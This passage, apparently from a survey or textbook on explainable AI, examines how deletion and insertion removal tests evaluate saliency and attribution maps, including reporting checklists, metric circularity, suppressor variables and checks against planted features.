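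The checklist applies to attribution studies in general, so it leaves out several settings that matter for removal tests. One of its examples reports an insertion area of 0.74 for Integrated Gradients on a ResNet-50, but not the number of pixels restored per step or the result for random order. Without those details, nobody could reproduce the figure or judge whether it is good. Wickstrøm and colleagues list some of the missing settings, including the step size, the replacement and the way of summarising the curve. The table combines both lists with other choices that can change a result.

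| Item | Details to report |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Architecture and training data; logit, probability or accuracy; which class; whether the attribution explains the same output |
| Features | Pixels, patches, words or tokens, and how scores are combined within each |
| Attribution settings | Baseline input, number of samples or integration steps, random seeds |
| Treatment of scores | Signed or absolute values, smoothing, normalisation, handling of ties |
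| Removal order | Most relevant first, least relevant first, or both |
| Replacement | Exact value or method, and whether the attribution uses the same one |
| Steps | Number of features per step and the share removed by the end |
| Retraining | Whether the test uses the original model, a fine-tuned copy or a new one |
| Summary | Full formula, including any division by the number of steps, and whether high or low is good |
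| Random control | Result for random order, with holes of similar size and shape |
| Variation | Number of inputs, spread of the individual scores, and how often each method wins |

These details let other people repeat a test, but they don't prevent a researcher from trying 18 combinations and publishing the most favourable one. Choosing the settings before seeing any results, or publishing the results for every combination, would prevent this. Wickstrøm and colleagues also suggest an open database of standardised results, which would let readers compare a new result with earlier ones obtained under the same settings.

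## Whether a high score means a correct explanation

Even if a team reports every setting of a removal test and gets the same ranking each time they repeat it, the test may still give high scores to incorrect maps. This is harder to check than reliability, because it requires an independent idea of what a correct map would look like.

### Methods that share the test's definition of importance

An attribution method has an advantage when it removes features in the same way as the test, as the comparisons of shared baselines showed. Covert and colleagues measured this advantage on a 14-layer convolutional network for MNIST digits. Two of the methods they compared computed Shapley values. The first replaced missing pixels with zeros, and the second used a surrogate, a second network trained to reproduce the original network's predictions from incomplete images.

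They then ran deletion and insertion on 100 digits, varying how the test handled missing pixels. They recorded the loss, which rises as predictions get worse, so a good score is a high loss for deletion and a low loss for insertion.

| How the test handles missing pixels | Deletion: zero-based attribution | Deletion: surrogate-based attribution | Insertion: zero-based attribution | Insertion: surrogate-based attribution |
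|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets them to zero | 10.29 | 4.44 | 0.134 | 0.347 |
| Uses the surrogate | 0.47 | 3.15 | 0.100 | 0.014 |
| Uses a new model trained with missing pixels | 0.69 | 3.73 | 0.054 | 0.015 |

Each attribution scored clearly best when the test removed pixels the same way the attribution did. The new model is less neutral than it seems, because, as Covert and colleagues point out, it approximates the same thing as the surrogate, the best prediction from the visible pixels. It also measures how much information those pixels contain rather than how the original network used them.

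Replacing features with zeros also misses evidence from absent features, as it does in malware detection. The gap at the top of a handwritten four distinguishes it from a nine, but the gap's pixels are already zero, so neither the zero-based attribution nor the zero-based test can account for them.

One reply is that the circularity is harmless. Covert and colleagues trace feature removal to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, a standard way of reasoning about causes by removing one factor and seeing whether the outcome changes. If an attribution claims to describe what happens when features go missing, removing them is the right way to check it, and methods that compute the effect well should score highest. This defence is sound, but it covers only the kind of removal used in the test, so a good score when features are set to zero is not evidence about other ways of removing them.

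A method that defines importance the same way as the test also won't necessarily score highest. Huang and Chan note that Value Zeroing should in theory set the upper bound for deletion and insertion on language models if the test records probabilities, because it measures the effect of zeroing directly. That is true if each token's effect is independent of the others. In the earlier model $0.6\max(a,b) + 0.3c + 0.1d$, occlusion exactly measures the effect of removing each feature on its own, yet its ranking was barely better than random on deletion. The test removes features cumulatively, so the score also depends on whether the separate effects still hold when several features are gone.

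### Training an explainer on the score

The circularity is greatest when the score is the training objective. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) trains a network called AHA to produce saliency maps with low deletion and high insertion scores. Training on these scores is difficult because they depend on sorting the pixels by importance. A slight change to a map usually leaves the order of the pixels, and therefore the score, unchanged, so the score doesn't indicate how to improve the map.

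Their solution is a soft version of sorting. For regions with scores $a_i$ and evenly spaced target values $p_j$ for each rank, they compute

$$L_{ij} = -(a_i - p_j)^2,$$

add random noise and divide by a temperature $\tau$. They then turn the results into positive weights and rescale the rows and columns until each adds up to 1. The weight for region $i$ and rank $j$ now shows how far the region occupies that rank. Adding the weights for the top $k$ ranks gives a mask that removes regions partially.

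For example, if two regions' scores differ by 0.4, with target values of 1 and 0.5, $\tau = 0.1$ and no noise, the mask for the top rank removes 88 per cent of the higher-scoring region and 12 per cent of the other. If the scores are equal, it removes half of each. A small change in a score now changes the mask slightly, so the explainer can learn by gradient descent. The explainer's main objective is the soft deletion score minus the soft insertion score.

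Schinagl and colleagues warn that training on individual pixels could lead the explainer to exploit fine-grained weaknesses of the classifier. They therefore average the map over a grid of 7 to 28 cells per side, vary the grid's size and position, and penalise isolated peaks.

The test of AHA used the vision transformer ViT-B/16 and all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, with results averaged over black, grey and blurred replacements. The table gives the results for the predicted class. Average drop is the percentage fall in the class score when the image is multiplied by the map, and lower is better.

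| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.286 | 0.498 | 84.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 | 22.9 |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 48.7 |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 11.2 |
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 15.9 |
| AHA with refinement | 0.121 | 0.649 | 12.5 |

MDA searches for the best removal order separately for each image, and TIS measures the effect of dropping sets of tokens. Refinement means three extra training steps on the test image. AHA beat TIS on insertion only with these steps, and TIS still had the best average drop. On ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, refined AHA had a better deletion score than Grad-CAM (0.158 against 0.275) but a worse insertion score (0.608 against 0.627).

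Schinagl and colleagues also used three tests that AHA had not trained on, this time without refinement.

| Test | TIS | MDA | AHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROAD, LeRF minus MoRF | 0.543 | 0.498 | 0.555 |
| MAS, which also uses the sizes of the scores | 0.230 | 0.497 | 0.471 |
| Overlap with object outlines | 0.586 | 0.702 | 0.667 |

The first two rows use ViT-B/16 and the last uses the related ViT-B/32. Higher is better in all three. Schinagl and colleagues conclude that the maps are more than a by-product of the training objective. The ROAD result partly supports this, because the ranking still works with a different fill. But ROAD also removes features in order, and Bach and colleagues had good reasons for rejecting object outlines as the standard for a correct map. None of the three tests compares the maps with features the model is known to use.

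Schinagl and colleagues also used the explainer trained for ViT-B/32 to explain ViT-B/16. Its maps got an insertion score minus deletion score of 0.650, lower than the 0.715 from the explainer trained for ViT-B/16 but higher than the 0.624 from MDA maps optimised for ViT-B/16. Schinagl and colleagues suggest that both models rely on similar evidence when they classify a photograph correctly, so the transferred maps may well be right. But it seems a map can score highly mainly by locating the object, with little information specific to the model.

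In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) also train an explainer on the insertion curve. They report good results on other measures and that their maps change when the network's weights are randomised. Randomising the weights can expose a map that ignores the model, but a map can depend on the model and still describe it wrongly.

Some metrics give high scores to useless maps, even ones made without training. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, describes Fake-CAM, an absurdly wrong attribution that can beat leading methods on existing metrics. Average drop is easy to exploit this way. A map that gives every pixel the highest possible score leaves the whole image visible, so the class score doesn't fall at all, even though the map doesn't show which part mattered. Deletion and insertion are less exposed to this trick, because a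 map with equal scores everywhere gives no useful order for removing or adding pixels.

### Adversarial drops and other routes to a high score

A steep fall in the output can come from an adversarial change, as in the inpainted photograph of the Greater Swiss Mountain Dog. Removing pixels in the order given by Integrated Gradients made the output fall steeply and then level off, while the orders given by occlusion and LRP kept lowering it until the evidence for the class was gone. Integrated Gradients had identified the pixels to which the network was most sensitive, but not everything that supported the label.

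A single average can hide this difference. Two curves with made-up numbers show how.

| Share removed | Steep fall, then stall | Steady fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.37 |

The stalled curve has the better average, even though the other ranking overtakes it after half the image has been removed. Stopping the test at 25 per cent would make the stalled curve's lead much larger. Plotting the whole curve at least shows the stall.

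The drop still shows that the pixels Integrated Gradients ranked first are a good guide to which small changes would upset the prediction, but they are a poor guide to what made the network recognise a dog. Insertion helps to distinguish pixels that contain the evidence from those that merely disrupt the network. If the top-ranked pixels contain the evidence, restoring only those pixels should bring the prediction back, whereas restoring scattered, disruptive pixels usually won't.

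Insertion can also be exploited. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, optimised the insertion score directly with a method called EQO. For each of several fractions of the image, EQO searches for a mask that keeps that fraction and makes the class score as high as possible. Each smaller mask must fit inside the next larger one, and the final map is the average of the masks. Without further constraints, EQO had the highest insertion score on every network they tried, but its maps were noisy and fragmented. The same optimisation could also produce the target prediction from an all-black image.

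To find out how the network reached these predictions, Zhang and McMillan looked at its internal channels, each of which responds to a learned pattern. On the intact photograph, they switched off channels one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss lowered the class probability most. They stopped when the probability had fallen below half its original value. They then repeated the insertion test with the same channels switched off and computed

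$$\rho = \frac{\text{insertion score without those channels}}{\text{original insertion score}}.$$

A low $\rho$ means that the partial images depended on the same channels as the original prediction. For unconstrained EQO, $\rho$ was about 0.79 to 0.82, so the insertion score kept about four fifths of its value when those channels were switched off. Switching them off cut the probability for the intact photograph by more than half, so the partial images evidently produced the prediction largely through other channels.

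A defender of insertion could reply that it tests inputs, not internal channels. If a set of pixels restores the prediction, those pixels are sufficient for it, whichever channels the network uses. Zhang and McMillan accept that a high score shows this for the particular sequence of images in the test. This defense is weaker for the black image, which has no content that could count as evidence.

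Their remedy, ClipGrad, blocks any step in the search that would move an internal activation further from its value on the intact photograph. Zhang and McMillan report that this restores dependence on the original channels and gives more coherent maps, although the stricter version loses more of EQO's gain in insertion. It is unsurprising that activations stay close to their original values, since ClipGrad enforces this. The lower $\rho$ is better evidence because the choice of channels doesn't depend on the attribution method. The constraints on the search are therefore probably part of the reason EQO and AHA produced very different maps despite having similar objectives.

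### Features that only cancel noise

Removal tests can also be right about a model but mislead people about the data. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) studies features that have no statistical relation to the correct answer but help a model predict it. The two-input model in the discussion of ROAR relied on such a feature.

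In that model, let the correct answer $y$ be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the noise $n$ have a mean of 0 and be independent of $y$. Then

$$x_1 = y + n, \qquad x_2 = n, \qquad f = x_1 - x_2 = y.$$

The output is always right, although $x_2$ alone gives no information about $y$. The table shows three cases with $y = 1$. Removing an input means replacing it with its mean, which is 0.

| Noise $n$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output | Output without $x_2$ | Output without $x_1$ |
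|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

In the last case, removing $x_2$ makes a correct answer wrong, while removing $x_1$ raises the output. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives $x_1$ a score of −1 and $x_2$ a score of 2, and this ranking scores well on a removal test. Yet only $x_1$ carries information about $y$ by itself.

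Over a whole dataset, removing $x_2$ would change a perturbation curve of accuracy but not one of average outputs. The average output for $y = 1$ stays the same because the noise averages zero, but accuracy falls from 100 per cent to about 84 per cent if the noise follows a standard normal distribution.

Wilming and colleagues derive the result for the best possible linear classifier when the noise in the two inputs is only partly correlated. They approximate pixel flipping by setting an input's weight to zero and measuring the increase in the squared error. For the suppressor this gives

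$$e_2 = \alpha^2 c^2 s_1^2,$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on $x_1$, $c$ is the correlation between the two noise terms and $s_1$ is the standard deviation of the noise in $x_1$. The importance is above zero whenever the noise is correlated. With $c = 0.8$ and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the formulas give 1.02 for $x_1$ and 0.25 for $x_2$. Keeping only the top-ranked features doesn't reliably solve the problem, because the suppressor's weight can be more than twice the weight of the informative input.

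They object because, by their definition, a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the correct answer. They argue that people assume such an association when told that a feature is important. A pathologist who sees a highlighted area of tissue, for example, may look for signs of disease there. The gradient, LIME, Integrated Gradients and the usual form of SHAP all give the suppressor a non-zero score. The covariance between each input and the model's output is one method that doesn't. In the example, it is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$.

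One can reply that the model does use $x_2$. If a sensor fault fixed $x_2$ at zero, the predictions would get worse, and an explanation that marked $x_2$ as unimportant would hide the cause. Wilming and colleagues' definition also gives $x_2$ the same status in $f = x_1$, which ignores it, and in $f = x_1 - x_2$, which uses it. Covert and colleagues similarly distinguish the information a feature carries from its use in the model's calculation, and they consider either legitimate to explain.

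Interactions between features are a worse problem for the definition. Suppose $y$ is 1 when two fair coin flips differ and −1 when they match. Neither flip alone has any association with $y$, so both are unimportant under the definition, although together they determine $y$. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only a linear case and that complex settings need clearer definitions.

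The reply is the stronger argument for faithfulness as Jacovi and Goldberg define it, because the question is what the model used. The objection is stronger when researchers use a model to learn about the world, because a high removal score doesn't show that a highlighted gene or area of tissue is related to a disease.

### Checking against known answers

The most direct check of a removal test would be to take a model whose important features are known and see whether the test ranks a correct map above several wrong ones. Testers can know the important features if they construct the data, train the model to rely on a planted feature, or write the model by hand.

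Wilming and colleagues had earlier built a linear dataset with 64 features in which they knew every statistical relation between the features and the label. Most of the attribution methods they tried highlighted suppressors, which counted as errors under their definition. A map that matched the model's actual weights would also have failed, so even when these relations are known, the benchmark's designers first have to decide what importance means.

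Covert and colleagues used a census dataset with only 12 features, so they could train a separate model for every subset of features and see how the predicted probability of a high income changed with the features available. They treated the attributions from these models as correct and compared other methods against them for 256 people. Attributions computed with a surrogate model were closest on average, though they occasionally had large errors. Filling in missing features with fixed typical values usually gave quite different attributions. The reference attributions describe the information available in the data, and computing them is impractical for images, which have too many feature subsets.

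Expert knowledge is a weaker substitute. In data on 510 breast-cancer patients and 100 genes, most of the methods Covert and colleagues tested gave the highest rank to ESR1, a gene already linked to the disease in the medical literature. But they chose not to grade the methods by known associations, because the literature often leaves it unclear whether an association is real.

Schinagl and colleagues planted a feature in ViT-B/16 by training it for one more pass through ImageNet, with a small white circle in every training photograph of sunglasses. The altered model then classified 100 per cent of sunglasses photographs with the circle correctly. They explained this model with an AHA explainer trained only on the original model. At first the maps highlighted the usual features of the class. As the refinement steps used the altered model's outputs to improve the deletion and insertion scores,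 the highlights moved to the circle.

This is encouraging for the two scores, because improving them led the map towards a feature the model had almost certainly learned to use. It also suggests that explainers trained in advance may still describe the old model after someone has changed it. The evidence is a set of example images for one class, with no count of how often the circle came first. Perfect accuracy also doesn't show how much the model still relied on the sunglasses. A stronger check would be to add the circle to photographs of other objects and count how many the model then labels "sunglasses".

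Success with a planted feature may not carry over to ordinary models. The circle is small and easy to cover, and it is probably enough for the prediction by itself. In an ordinary photograph, the evidence for "dog" is spread over the face, fur and background. Some of it is redundant, and covering it leaves visible holes. Small models written by hand have a similar limitation, because their designers usually choose inputs that can be removed cleanly. A removal test that fails on planted features is unlikely to be reliable elsewhere, but passing is much weaker evidence that a test is reliable.

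### What the order of the scores leaves out

An attribution can rank the features perfectly and still give them the wrong scores. In the discussion of AOPC, the false scores 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04 did as well as the correct scores 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. They also pass a separate check on faithfulness described in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, because they add up to the correct total. The paper notes that methods designed to satisfy this check pass it trivially.

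Counting the sizes of the attributions as well as their order can change which method scores better. On the photographs that MDA's designers had selected, AHA beat MDA by 0.716 to 0.624 on insertion minus deletion, which uses only the order. MDA was slightly ahead on MAS, which also uses the sizes.

A map can also have the wrong signs and still rank the features correctly. Suppose the correct scores are 0.8, 0.1 and −0.3, so the last feature counts against the class. Adding 0.4 to each gives 1.2, 0.5 and 0.1. The order is the same, so every removal test gives the same result, but the last feature now appears to count in favour of the class. This would mislead someone trying to find out why a model was unsure.

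Interactions are a harder problem, because a list with one score per feature has no place for them. Compare two models with all inputs at 1:

$$f = 0.4a + 0.3b + 0.3c, \qquad g = 0.4a + 0.6bc.$$

The Shapley values are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for both functions. In $f$, inputs $b$ and $c$ contribute separately, while in $g$ neither has any effect without the other. Removing the inputs in the order $a, b, c$ gives outputs of 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0 for $f$, and 1, 0.6, 0 and 0 for $g$. The same scores therefore get a better (lower) deletion average on $g$, 0.40 against 0.475, although they don't show that $b$ and $c$ affect $g$ only together.

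Model $g$ also shows that the best order can depend on how many features the tester keeps. The best single input is $a$, with an output of 0.4, but the best pair is $b$ and $c$, with 0.6. Møller and colleagues prove that the order with the best insertion area starts with the best set of every size if these sets are nested, meaning that each one contains the next smaller one. Additive models meet this condition, but $g$ doesn't, because its best pair leaves out $a$. Any order that gives the best output for $g$ at one of these two sizes therefore gives a lower output than possible at the other.

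Removal tests also don't measure whether people can use an explanation. Covert and colleagues describe a trade-off between completeness and simplicity. They cite a user study in which people were less likely to understand SHAP plots than simpler explanations, and another in which longer explanations took more time and effort and sometimes kept people from drawing the right conclusions. A short list of features may therefore help a doctor or a security analyst more than a complete map with a better deletion score. To find out, researchers would need to give both to the people who will use them and measure which leads to better decisions.
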